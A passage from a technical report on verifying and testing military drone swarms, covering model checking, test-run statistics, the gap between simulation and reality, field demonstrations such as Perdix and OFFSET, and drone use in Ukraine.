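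The researchers could then check statements about the whole swarm. Searching uses up energy and food replaces it, so they asked whether the swarm's energy would ever run low. In a model where food gradually became scarce, they verified that the swarm's total energy would never fall below 95% of its starting level during the run.

They also calculated a probability of 0.59 that, from 2,000 seconds onwards, the swarm would have at least as much energy as it started with. This figure covers a range of swarm sizes and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, so it is not the reliability of any particular swarm. In their simulations, 100 robots gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost it when the chance was lower. A commander would need the probability for the conditions of the mission, or for the worst conditions the drones might meet.

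The method of Konur and colleagues would not work for the hospital requirement without changes. Their equations track average numbers of robots and round fractions to the nearest whole robot. Rounding makes little difference to the energy of 500 robots, but it can remove a rare event. If the equations put an average of 0.001 drones in the hospital zone, rounding to zero removes the violation from the model. The engineers would need a model that keeps the chance of each individual move.

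They would also need to know those chances very accurately. Twenty drones flying for 30 minutes spend 600 drone-minutes in the air, so to meet the requirement, each drone's chance of straying into the zone must be below about 1 in 600,000 per minute. The software will do the arithmetic correctly, but its answer will be wrong if the estimate entered is wrong, and a few dozen flights cannot establish a rate that low.

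When a model is too large for an exhaustive search, engineers can use statistical model checking, which means running the model many times at random and estimating the probability from the share of runs that satisfy the property. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt used both methods on a system rather like the one in the valley, a swarm of flying vehicles that search for a target by rules based on foraging ants. The statistical estimate has a margin of error, and estimating the chance of a very rare event takes a great many runs.

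### Checking a swarm of any size

A check on a swarm of twenty drones does not cover a swarm of nineteen. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio, computer scientists at Imperial College London, give the example of ten flying robots that hold a formation until an eleventh joins and disrupts it. Losing a drone could also disrupt a formation, which is a serious problem for a military swarm because the enemy will try to shoot drones down.

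If the swarm has a known maximum size, engineers can deal with this by adding a seventh state, "lost", to the counting model. For the twenty search drones, this raises the number of cases from 53,130 to 230,230, which is still small. The problem is harder for a developer who wants to certify a design once and sell it in swarms of any size.

Parameterised verification aims to determine whether a property holds for swarms of every size at once. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a method that follows a few robots individually and represents all the others by one abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states the others are in but not how many are in each. If the property holds in this model, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model allows some behaviour that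 no actual swarm could produce. The software then looks for a cutoff, a size beyond which adding robots doesn't change the result, and checks every size up to it.

They tried this on the alpha algorithm, with a 5 × 5 grid and an alpha of two. The software took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three robots, and the results showed that the algorithm does not guarantee contact in any swarm of more than two. On this model, a swarm of thirty robots is no more guaranteed to stay together than a swarm of three. Checking each size separately could not have shown this, and the software ran out of time at seven robots when they checked that way.

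The result applies to one setting of the algorithm. Dixon and colleagues note that simulations of the algorithm typically use about 40 robots and an alpha of 5, 10 or 15. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model also left out collision avoidance and assumed that the robots were identical, fairly simple and confined to a finite space.

The general verification problem is also undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every swarm and every property. Individual cases may still be solvable, as the alpha algorithm was. But for another design the search for a cutoff might never end, and an engineer could not tell whether to keep waiting. The problem remains undecidable when the robots behave probabilistically. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* presents a method that works for some of these swarms but not all.

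In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, a second paper from 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio address the narrower, easier question of whether a swarm above some size always has a given property. For swarms that fit their model, their procedure always reaches an answer. They used it to check whether robots running the beta algorithm, an improved version of alpha, eventually form a single cluster and stay in it. The answer was no for every swarm of 16 or more.

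That answer means at least one sequence of moves prevents a stable cluster from forming, but it does not show how often this would happen. The arena was also only 5 × 5 squares, so sixteen robots would be far more crowded than drones searching a valley. An engineer could not apply the number 16 to another setting, but she could repeat the procedure with a model of her own swarm.

### Controllers that learn

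These methods need a controller with a manageable number of states, and a learned controller usually does not have one. It is often a neural network that takes in numbers, such as the distances to the nearest drones, and produces a speed and a heading. Its behaviour depends on many values adjusted during training, and an engineer cannot read rules such as "turn round if fewer than two neighbours answer" from them.

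*AERoS* does not cover robots that adapt by learning. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest combining it with AMLAS, which deals with components trained in advance on labelled examples. AMLAS might cover a camera system that distinguishes trucks from tractors. It suits a drone that has learned to search by trial and error less well, since nobody has labelled the right move for each situation.

The hospital rule stays the same, and engineers have ways to check a network against it. One is to calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. They might show, for example, that a drone close to the zone always turns away if its neighbours are at least 50 metres from it. For a swarm, they must repeat the calculation step by step, because each drone's movement changes what the others sense.

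The limits tend to widen with each step. If they widen by 5% each time, one metre of uncertainty about a drone's position becomes about 130 metres after 100 steps. The calculation may then be unable to rule out a violation even if none could occur. Whether engineers can check a swarm this way therefore depends on the network and the length of the mission as well as the number of drones.

Drones that learn during the mission may end up using a controller that nobody has checked. Engineers can avoid some of the verification work by checking a simple safety filter that overrides the neural network when necessary, instead of checking the network itself.

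### How a proof can mislead

A proof can be correct and still give a commander false confidence if the requirement it proves is wrong. Dixon and colleagues' formula required only that each robot keep regaining contact with at least one other. As they point out, a swarm of four could split into two pairs that never meet again and still satisfy the formula. This did not affect their study, which used at most three robots, but anyone who reused the formula for a larger swarm could prove that it holds and wrongly conclude that the swarm will stay together.

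The hospital requirement has a similar weakness. Suppose that one mission in 100 is flown in strong wind, and that drones enter the zone on 9% of those missions and on no others. The overall rate is 0.9 violations per 1,000 missions, so the swarm passes. But a commander who sends it out on a windy day faces a risk 90 times what the requirement seems to allow. A separate limit for each kind of weather in which the drones may fly would be better.

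In other cases the requirement is sound but the model is not. With two robots, the alpha algorithm passed only when the robots in the model moved at the same time. It failed when they could move at different rates or took turns. The researchers tried different rates first. That version looks more realistic, since no two motors are identical, but it allowed one robot to take hundreds of steps while the other stood still. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times during each step, so the researchers concluded that simultaneous movement was the better description. They were probably right, but that conclusion depended on their judgement and could not have come from the software.

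A mistake of this kind is more dangerous when it hides a failure than when it produces a false alarm. As a first simplification, Konur and colleagues left collision avoidance out of their model of 100 to 500 foraging robots. In the cloakroom model, five robots in a room less than four metres wide were avoiding collisions more often than they were searching, picking up or dropping off. If the foraging robots were as crowded, a model without avoidance would greatly overstate how much food they collected. Leaving avoidance out of the hospital model could be worse, because a drone swerving away from its neighbour is among the most likely to cross the boundary.

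For military use, the most serious omission from all the models above is an enemy trying to make the swarm fail. The 2024 cloakroom study lists adversarial surroundings as a key challenge for future work on designing controllers. An enemy makes probabilities especially unreliable. The figure for the search drones might be based on the assumption that a vehicle resembling the target is parked beside the hospital on one mission in 5,000, but an enemy who has noticed how the drones gather could park one there every time.

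Engineers can model an opponent as a player whose moves have no fixed probabilities, then calculate the highest chance of a violation that any choice of moves could produce. If that chance is still below 1 in 1,000, the result holds whichever of the modelled moves the enemy chooses, but it does not cover moves the engineers left out.

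## Testing in simulation and on laboratory robots

A model check covers every case in a simplified world. In testing, engineers run the swarm's control software in a simulator or on real robots, which leaves out less of the world but shows only what happens in the runs they make. How far they can rely on the results depends on the number of runs and how closely those runs resemble the mission.

### One swarm, three kinds of test

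Abeywickrama and colleagues compared their model of the cloakroom swarm with two simulators and a set of physical robots. In each case, five robots, each 25 centimetres across, searched a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers, the platforms that hold the jackets. The robots took any carrier they found to a deposit zone along the right-hand wall. Each run lasted 200 seconds, and the researchers recorded whether the robots kept out of the red zone by the fire exit.

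The low-fidelity simulator leaves out most of the physics. Its robots recognize every object perfectly, and carriers vanish once delivered. The high-fidelity simulator includes gravity, friction, collisions and noise, leaves delivered carriers on the floor, and runs the same code as the physical robots. In the physical trials, cameras around the room tracked markers on the robots, so faults in the robots' sensors could not distort the results.

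| Test | Runs | Time with a robot in the red zone, per 200-second run |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | 1,000 | 14 seconds (7%) |
| High-fidelity simulation | 10 | 46 seconds (23%) |
| Physical robots | 5 | 73 seconds (37%) |

The robots broke the rule in all three kinds of test, but for widely differing lengths of time. There was a similar gap in the time they spent in the amber strip around the red zone. On average, more than one robot was in the strip for 11 seconds in the high-fidelity simulation and 44 seconds in the physical trials, and a single robot was in it for 31 and 80 seconds respectively.

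The violation is unsurprising, because nothing in the experiment steered the robots away from the exit and the tape on the floor was for human observers. The red zone takes up about 11% of the floor, so if five robots wandered evenly over the room, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time. The physical robots came fairly close to that figure.

The differences are harder to interpret. Abeywickrama and colleagues point to the robots' random movement, differences in how they were programmed at each level, and small inaccuracies that build up during a run. They think averaging over many more trials might narrow the gap, but physical trials cost too much to test this. The cameras also sometimes lost sight of robots, once for 22.8 seconds. Still, the time in the red zone rose at each more realistic level of testing. If the rule had allowed 20 seconds, the swarm would have passed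 in the least realistic simulator and failed in the physical trials.

The only change the researchers made as a result of this work was to add a separate state for dropping off a carrier to their low-fidelity simulator, which had originally sent a robot straight from picking up one carrier to searching for the next. They also proposed a radio beacon at the fire exit that robots would be designed to avoid, better dispersal to prevent clusters, and a random time limit on collision avoidance so that robots do not keep dodging one another indefinitely. They had not yet tested these proposals, so the study shows that cheap tests can find a fault but does not show that the repairs work.

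### How many clean runs are enough

The cloakroom figures are amounts of time and do not give the share of runs in which the swarm broke the rule. That share matters for the twenty search drones because the requirement is fewer than one violation of the hospital zone per 1,000 missions.

Suppose the true chance of a violation is *p* on every mission. The chance of *n* missions in a row without one is

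(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% at 2,995 missions. An engineer who sees 2,995 clean runs can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes the test, which would pass a swarm with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 no more than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this swarm has a 95% chance of being safe.

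| Clean runs | Violation rate they rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% or more |
| 30 | 9.5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A swarm that commits a violation on one mission in eleven could still complete thirty flights without one, which would look impressive at a demonstration. Testers could not realistically fly all 2,995 missions with physical drones. At eight half-hour missions a day, that would take just over a year, and any change to the drones' rules during that time would mean starting again.

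A swarm that meets the requirement may also fail this test. If its true violation rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time. The team could instead plan a test that allows one violation, which takes about 4,740 runs.

The arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent and their conditions are as varied as those of the mission. Running a simulation 2,995 times with the same starting positions and random numbers gives the same result every time. If every run has light wind and no ambulance near the hospital, the results don't show how the swarm would behave on a windy day with an ambulance outside. Setting a separate limit for each of five kinds of weather would take about 15,000 clean runs in total.

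Engineers can easily vary wind and starting positions, but they can only test conditions they have thought of. Garzón Ramos and Hauert observe that most automatic methods for designing swarms deal mainly with uncertainty that comes from the swarm itself, within controlled limits. Tests that engineers build around such a design can have the same weakness.

### Testing drones one at a time

Single drones are much cheaper to test. After about 30,000 clean solo flights, an engineer could be confident that one drone's chance of straying into the hospital zone is below 1 in 10,000. If twenty drones each had exactly that chance and strayed independently, the chance that at least one did so would be

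1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.2%,

which is twice the permitted rate. Good results for each drone can thus add up to a failure for the swarm even if the drones ignore one another.

Drones in a swarm react to one another, so the 0.2% may be too high or too low. If drones stray in groups, the violations are concentrated in fewer missions and the swarm's rate is lower. But flying together may also make each drone more likely to stray, and solo flights don't test how a drone swerves to avoid its neighbours.

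*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes simulations in which a small error was introduced into one drone's satellite position. That drone avoided any collision, but its neighbours adjusted their flight to where it appeared to be, and one of them hit an obstacle or another drone. An engineer who tested the first drone alone would have seen a harmless error, and an inspection of the drone that crashed would have found no fault in it.

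### Statistical model checking

When a swarm is too large for an exhaustive search, statistical model checking uses random simulation runs to estimate the probability that a property holds. The engineer chooses a margin of error and a confidence level, and gives any liveness property a deadline so that each run can end. The software calculates how many runs it needs, varies them randomly, and checks each one. In an example from *ActivFORMS* (2019), the estimate is accurate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

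The number of runs comes from a statistical bound. The tool in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding theory, and a common form of the bound is

*n* = ln(2 ÷ *α*) ÷ (2*ε*²),

where *ε* is the margin and *α* is the permitted chance that the estimate falls outside it. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. That is too coarse for the hospital rule, since a result of "0%, give or take 1%" would not distinguish a safe swarm from one with ten times the permitted rate. A margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million runs.

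This is far more than 2,995 because the bound has to hold for any probability, including those near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. An engineer who only wants to know whether the rate is below a limit can use the test that needs 2,995 runs. If one simulated mission takes a minute of computing, those runs take about 50 hours on one processor, or less than an hour on 64.

*Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) proposed this combination of simulation and statistics to estimate how likely a swarm's emergent behaviour is. Newer tools model real robot software more closely. *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to full models of robot control systems, including the communication between their parts, though not to swarms.

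A swarm's failures can be rare enough for testers to miss. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, published in November 2026, Horaira (2026) simulated drones that arrange themselves into a picture without a leader while some of them drop out without warning. Drones overlapped, the study's measure of a collision, in 5 of 21,088 runs. At that rate, a team that made 1,000 runs would have a 79% chance of seeing no collisions.

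These results support a collision rate below about 1 in 2,000 only if all the runs are treated as alike, which understates the risk for large swarms. Four of the five collisions happened in jams among 150 or 300 drones, while many of the runs used far smaller swarms. Horaira had proved that the drones cannot collide as long as each has a safe region to move into. That condition can fail in a dense jam, so the proof may not apply where most of the collisions happened.

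### Searching for failures

In random sampling, nothing goes wrong in most runs. A search uses the result of each run to choose a harder one, so it is more likely to reveal how the swarm fails, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often that happens.

Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, compared the two approaches on ten simulated robots. The robots had to cross a six-metre-square arena as a flock, and the search tried to place obstacles so that they would fail:

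1. It began with 20 random layouts and ran the swarm in each.
2. It scored each layout from 0, if the robots flocked perfectly, to 1, if they failed completely.
3. It combined features of high-scoring layouts, made a few random changes, and ran the swarm again.
4. It repeated this for 20 generations.

The researchers sorted the ways a flock could split into 20 types, by how much the parts differed in speed and direction. With 8,000 runs each, the search found 17 types and random testing found 9, all of which the search also found. The study covers only one flocking program and ignored collisions. But it shows that thousands of random runs can miss whole classes of failure that a search finds in the same number of runs.

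Yao and colleagues built two tools that search for the chain of events in which one drone's position error makes another crash. They tested the tools on simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones running two well-known control algorithms. The first tool succeeded in 48.8% of cases on one algorithm and never on the other. The second tool's success rate averaged 60.2% on one and 86.5% on the other. Choosing promising pairs of drones, instead of picking them at random, raised the success rate more than tenfold for the first tool and more than fivefold for the second.

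The later tool found failures in the second algorithm in well over half the cases, but anyone who had used only the first tool might have concluded that the algorithm was safe. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it has already found known faults in similar swarms. The percentages are also not accident rates, because each search selected the error most likely to cause a crash.

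*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely path to a failure. Likely failures matter more to a commander than those that require a rare combination of events. Lee and Mengshoel tried the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A second version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so a team that has changed a swarm's rules could use it to look for failures the change introduced.

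Searches take many runs, so a fast simulator helps. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, use a simulator about ten times faster than the detailed one to predict which tests a single drone will fail, then confirm those failures in the detailed one. The method won two drone-testing competitions in 2025, but it misses failures that appear only in the detailed simulator. In the cloakroom, the fast simulator showed less than a third as much time in the red zone as the detailed one did.

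### Abrupt changes in group behaviour

A swarm's behaviour can change abruptly as its numbers grow. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of robots that push scattered objects to a target, with 1,000 runs for each swarm size from 1 to 20. Performance was best with about six robots. With ten or more, the runs split into two groups, one in which the robots did the job and another in which they got in one another's way and mostly failed.

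The same division appeared in a simulated warehouse with more than 3,000 robots. Congestion began to appear in a few runs at around 10,000 new arrivals per hour. Over a range of arrival rates, some runs worked at full capacity while others, with the same settings, delivered almost nothing. The average of such runs matches none of them, so reporting only the average can hide a complete breakdown.

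Kuckling and colleagues also built a mathematical model of congestion, in which robots work alone, share space, or block one another. In some versions of the model, adding one robot makes the whole swarm seize up. Removing that robot does not clear the jam, which lasts until the number of robots falls to a lower threshold. Close to the critical size, a swarm may work well for a long time before it breaks down. The researchers did not measure the predicted delay or lower threshold on robots, but the delay alone is a reason to test for at least as long as the mission will last.

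Factors other than size can also push a swarm over a threshold. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) describes robot experiments in which a communication delay could change the swarm's pattern. Earlier work on fixed-wing drones found that a flock could break up abruptly when its communication range did not suit how tightly the drones could turn.

Results from five robots may not carry over to fifty. Any two robots could interfere with each other, and the number of pairs rises from 10 to 1,225. If fifty robots use the same room, each has a tenth of the space. In a room ten times larger, the density stays the same, but messages that once reached every robot directly may have to be relayed by several others, and could arrive late or not at all.

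Engineers can look for the thresholds before they choose a swarm's size. Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, draw maps modelled on the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. They vary two settings, such as the number of robots and the width of their field of view, run each combination several times, and colour the map by how often the wanted behaviour appears. A designer can then choose a point well inside a reliable area and see what will happen if a few robots fail to start. Early checks on real robots agreed with the maps.

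Each map shows only two settings at a time. The simple robots in the study have five settings (number, speed, turning rate, sensing distance and field of view). Trying ten values of each, with ten runs per combination, would take a million runs. A project funded by the US Air Force tried to reduce this work by looking for relations between settings. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Detection and Learning of Unexpected Behaviors of Systems of Dynamical Systems* (2017) describes four simulated drones that monitor a plume and sometimes bunch together, leaving part of the area unwatched. The approach assumes that swarms behave similarly when certain ratios are the same. If behaviour depends on the ratio of radio range to the spacing between drones, for instance, a test with a few drones is more informative when it keeps that ratio.

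### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a swarm's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on physical robots. It matters most near a threshold, where small errors in simulating each drone can make the prediction for the group completely wrong.

Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, measured such a threshold with ten real drones flying outdoors near Bordeaux. Each drone reacted to the two neighbours that influenced it most. A setting called the alignment gain controlled how strongly it turned to match their direction. At low gain the drones milled about in a loose group, and at high gain all flew in the same direction. When the researchers switched the gain from low to high, the drones lined up within about 5 seconds. When the researchers switched it back, the drones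 took about 15 seconds to loosen again.

The swarm changed from one state to the other at a gain of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation, but at 0.1 to 0.2 in the field. An engineer who relied on the simulator might have chosen 0.1, where the simulated drones were already steadily aligned, and put the real ones at the start of their most unstable range. Doubling the swarm to 20 drones, which the researchers did only in simulation, doubled the gain needed for alignment and made the change sharper.

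Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how a drone responds to commands. Wind, delays and lost messages added noise. Part of the shift may be specific to this experiment, because a ground station relayed the commands and reported the drones' positions only once a second. The researchers also had limited flight data, and one result near the threshold did not fit the pattern. The size of the shift matters more than the exact numbers, because it was large enough to put the swarm in a different state.

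Better simulators can narrow the gap. Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, flew one drone at a time in a detailed simulator and used the results to correct a simple one. They then trained teams of 3 to 18 drones in the corrected version. In the detailed simulator, these teams did better than teams trained in the uncorrected version in all 24 combinations of task and team size. Both simulators were software, so the study does not show how real drones would behave. The correction also contains no information about neighbouring drones, so it cannot fix errors in how the simple simulator models their effects on one another, such as the air that one drone's rotor pushes down onto the drone below.

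Engineers who can run only thirty real flights can learn more by measuring how close the drones come to the hospital zone than by counting how often they enter it. They can then compare the distances with the simulator's predictions for the same weather and starting positions. If the simulated drones usually turn back 200 metres from the boundary and the real ones at 60, a few flights are enough to show that the simulator is wrong. If the distances agree, the engineers have some reason to trust the simulator on ordinary missions, but less on the one mission in a thousand in which a drone enters the zone, which thirty flights will probably not include.

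## Testing in the field and learning from combat use

Thirty flights on a military range cannot establish that a swarm fails less than once in 1,000 missions, but they can expose it to conditions that nobody put into the simulator. Combat adds more of these conditions, including a real enemy trying to defeat the swarm. Both are poorly documented. Range runs are few and often described only by the maker or the armed forces, while hardly anyone outside the units involved knows how most of the many missions in a war went.

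### What a field trial adds

Weather is the most obvious condition that field testing adds. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes testing a drone that looks for vehicles with a camera. Heavy fog and snow-covered ground made the vehicles harder to recognize.

Terrain can matter more to a swarm than to a single drone, because hills and buildings can block the radio links between drones as well as those to their operator. Two drones that avoid each other by exchanging positions may collide behind a block of flats, although either would have flown past it safely alone. Jamming can cut the same links over open ground.

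Tests on a range can also show how a swarm behaves against an opponent, which a search of an empty valley cannot. In September 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that its defensive swarm had formed a three-dimensional "wall" in the air to block an opposing swarm at a US Army event.

Field trials still leave out many possible causes of failure. Verbruggen (2021) writes in *Drone swarms* that researchers rarely tested swarms outdoors, and that when they did, they used off-board communications, simple surroundings and missions, and just a few drones at a time. The ten drones that flew near Bordeaux, for instance, received their commands through a ground station, so the trial could not show how they would perform without one.

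A friendly force playing the enemy also tests a swarm less severely than a real enemy would. The organizers decide what the force may jam and when the exercise stops, and it has not spent months studying how the swarm behaves.

### Reading a demonstration

Sweden presented a drone swarm in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send back pictures from above snowy forests. The video shows that ten drones can fly together, but not whether they coordinated, because ten drones on preset routes could look the same. A tester could check by removing one drone in mid-flight. If the others take over its part of the forest, they are coordinating, and if a gap remains, they probably are not.

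Verbruggen gives an Indian military display as an example of the second kind. The media called it a swarm, but the drones did not interact or work out their own strategy.

The useful drone count is the number of real drones that flew at the same time and finished the task, which may be well below the number launched. Some test systems also mix real vehicles with simulated ones in the same exercise.

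Even a live attack may require little coordination. On 13 January 2026, one operator at a range in Florida used Auterion's software to send three armed drones against three targets at once. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports that the company called this a global first. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorized the use of lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, keeping the drones apart and the final approach. Because each drone had its own target, the drones may have had little to coordinate beyond timing and spacing.

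Human intervention can hide a failure. If a safety pilot takes over a drone just before it would hit a mast, spectators see no crash. A good report therefore lists every takeover and the reason for it. It also includes the number of attempts, since a company that films ten flights can choose to publish only the best one.

Finally, accounts from manufacturers and defence ministries are not independent, because manufacturers have products to sell and ministries have programmes to justify. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes swarms "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands" during a trial by Australian, British and American soldiers on Salisbury Plain. This is good evidence that the trial took place, but weak evidence of how often the drones identified targets correctly. An admission of failure is more credible, because the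 people making it would usually prefer not to.

When a trial fails, engineers need to know what kind of fault caused it. If a sensor, radio or program malfunctioned, the fault is an ordinary one and they can repair that part. If every part worked as designed and the group still did the wrong thing, the fault lies in the interaction between the drones.

### Perdix, Golden Horde and OFFSET

In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, from canisters designed for flares. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for about 20 minutes. The swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or left. The trial followed several smaller ones, including 90 missions over Alaska in 2015.

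The Pentagon announced in January 2017 that its test of Perdix drones had succeeded. The clearest result was that the hardware survived ejection at six-tenths of the speed of sound and at −10 °C. The flight is much weaker evidence that the drones work reliably as a group. However many drones fly, the flight counts as one run of the swarm, and a single clean run rules out only failure rates of 95% or more. Verbruggen accepts that the drones made decisions without human help, but she does not count Perdix as a fully fledged swarm. The public account describes a success, so it includes no failure that could be traced to the drones' rules, radios or airframes.

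In December 2020, researchers in the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested two weapons that they had fitted with swarming technology. Both carried a playbook of behaviours, which the software triggered depending on what the weapons encountered. Verbruggen reports that the mission failed because the weapons bombed the wrong target.

She does not give the cause. Emergent behaviour is unlikely, since only two weapons were involved and engineers had written the playbook in advance. An ordinary fault is more likely, such as bad target data, a software error or a message that never arrived. Either way, the playbook did not prevent the mistake. A library of behaviours limits what a weapon may do, but the weapon can carry out an approved behaviour perfectly and still hit the wrong thing.

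The largest of the three efforts was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme in which two teams built rival systems for controlling large groups of small drones and ground robots in towns. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023) describe the system built by their employer, the defence company Northrop Grumman. The company maintained more than 250 vehicles and tested them in mock battles at five military training ranges over four years. At the final experiment, in November 2021, one person controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

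The operator chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, rather than steering the 174 vehicles herself. The software then broke the tactic down into simpler actions, and those into instructions for individual robots. This comes closest to behavioural control. Taranta and colleagues say that "multi-robot system" is more accurate than "swarm", because researchers usually reserve "swarm" for groups of identical robots inspired by animals. The 174 vehicles are therefore good evidence that one person can command a large group, but they provide little evidence about robots that coordinate only by reacting to their neighbours.

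The best-documented fault was in the rival system. Its robots could communicate only through fixed access points, much as laptops use a Wi-Fi router, so two drones flying side by side could not exchange messages unless both were connected to an access point. In a built-up area they sometimes had no connection, which the rival team found raised the risk of collisions. Northrop Grumman's network let robots pass messages directly to one another.

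This was an ordinary communication fault, but tests of single drones would have missed its effect. To find such faults, a team has to cut the links in a trial with many drones close together, which is also when a collision is most likely.

None of these accounts documents a failure caused by emergent behaviour, but this gives limited reassurance because such behaviour had little chance to appear. Golden Horde and OFFSET relied largely on behaviours that people had written in advance, and Golden Horde used only two weapons. Testers would get better evidence by broadcasting a single command to drones that react to their neighbours, then varying the number of drones and their surroundings until something went wrong.

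### Swarms in use in late 2026

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest drone attacks in history, and the media often call them swarms. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, argues that neither side had used coordinated swarms on a large scale by August 2026. Russia used large numbers of drones with little coordination, while Ukraine achieved some coordination but not in large numbers.

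| What people call a swarm | How the drones coordinate | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Russian attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones | Each drone generally follows an assigned route, and there is no public evidence that they share out targets in flight | Targets and routes, before launch |
| Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack with 117 drones on Russian air bases in June 2025 | The drones did not act as a collective | Targets, positions and timing |
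| Ukrainian cargo flights under "multi-drone control" | Software plans all the routes together so that the drones do not collide | The destination area, and manual flying in the final minutes |
| Small Ukrainian attack groups using software from the company Swarmer | The drones share out roles and decide when to drop bombs and which of them does so | The target zone and the command to engage |

The Shahed attacks and Spiderweb are not swarms by UNIDIR's definition, because the drones did not coordinate. The cargo flights are a borderline case. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes how an operator marks an area on a map and the system then calculates every route. That resembles central planning, and the operator can switch to any drone with one click. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian unit had one operator running five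 bomber drones. The aim was to save manpower, which does not require the drones to coordinate.

Swarmer's system is the strongest candidate for a real swarm in combat. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarizes a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on it, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces more of the detail. A common mission used one reconnaissance drone and two bombers against a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone mapped the route, and the drones then decided among themselves which of them would release the bombs and when.

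This is close to ensemble-level control, although the reconnaissance drone guides the bombers like the leader of a hierarchical swarm. The difference hardly matters with three drones, since an operator can keep track of all of them, but it would with the "dozens or even thousands" that Cherevko says the technology could make possible.

It is unclear how much the operator decides. In the Journal's account, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is the enemy position. That could mean the operator looks at the trench and then orders the attack, or gives a conditional order before take-off. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the first arrangement, in which the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. But they develop such systems and argue that NATO should adopt them, so a buyer would need to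 see the actual sequence of commands to know which arrangement applies.

The Journal is independent, but it got its figures from users and makers. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had used as many as eight. Swarmer gave the figure of 25 drones, which referred to tests. The officer's figures deserve more weight than the company's because he had no product to sell, though he knew his own unit's use best.

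Outside Ukraine, the clearest public examples are trials. A representative of Auterion told Resilience Media that the company had demonstrated swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps. The British Army and its partners tested swarms on Salisbury Plain. None of these trials publicly tested the step from a few dozen drones on a range to a few hundred in a battle.

### A Swedish drone that chose its own target

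*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports a Swedish strike test in which the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The test involved one drone, not a swarm.

InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, dates the test to January. The drone flew over a snowy range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but never stepped in. The idea was not new, since the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself.

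Scaleout, which supplied the software, had published an account in February that apparently describes the same event. The software scores each detected object on criteria that people can set for the mission, and the drone goes after the object with the highest score. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to where the target was last seen and looks again. So the drone chose the vehicle based on what people had already decided would make one vehicle more valuable than another.

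Scaleout describes a drone with no network connection, while InternetUA mentions a link throughout the exercise. Both accounts could be true if the link was there only for the standby pilot and the drone did not depend on it. In that case, the test showed that the drone could operate without help, but it did not show what would happen if the drone went wrong and nobody could reach it.

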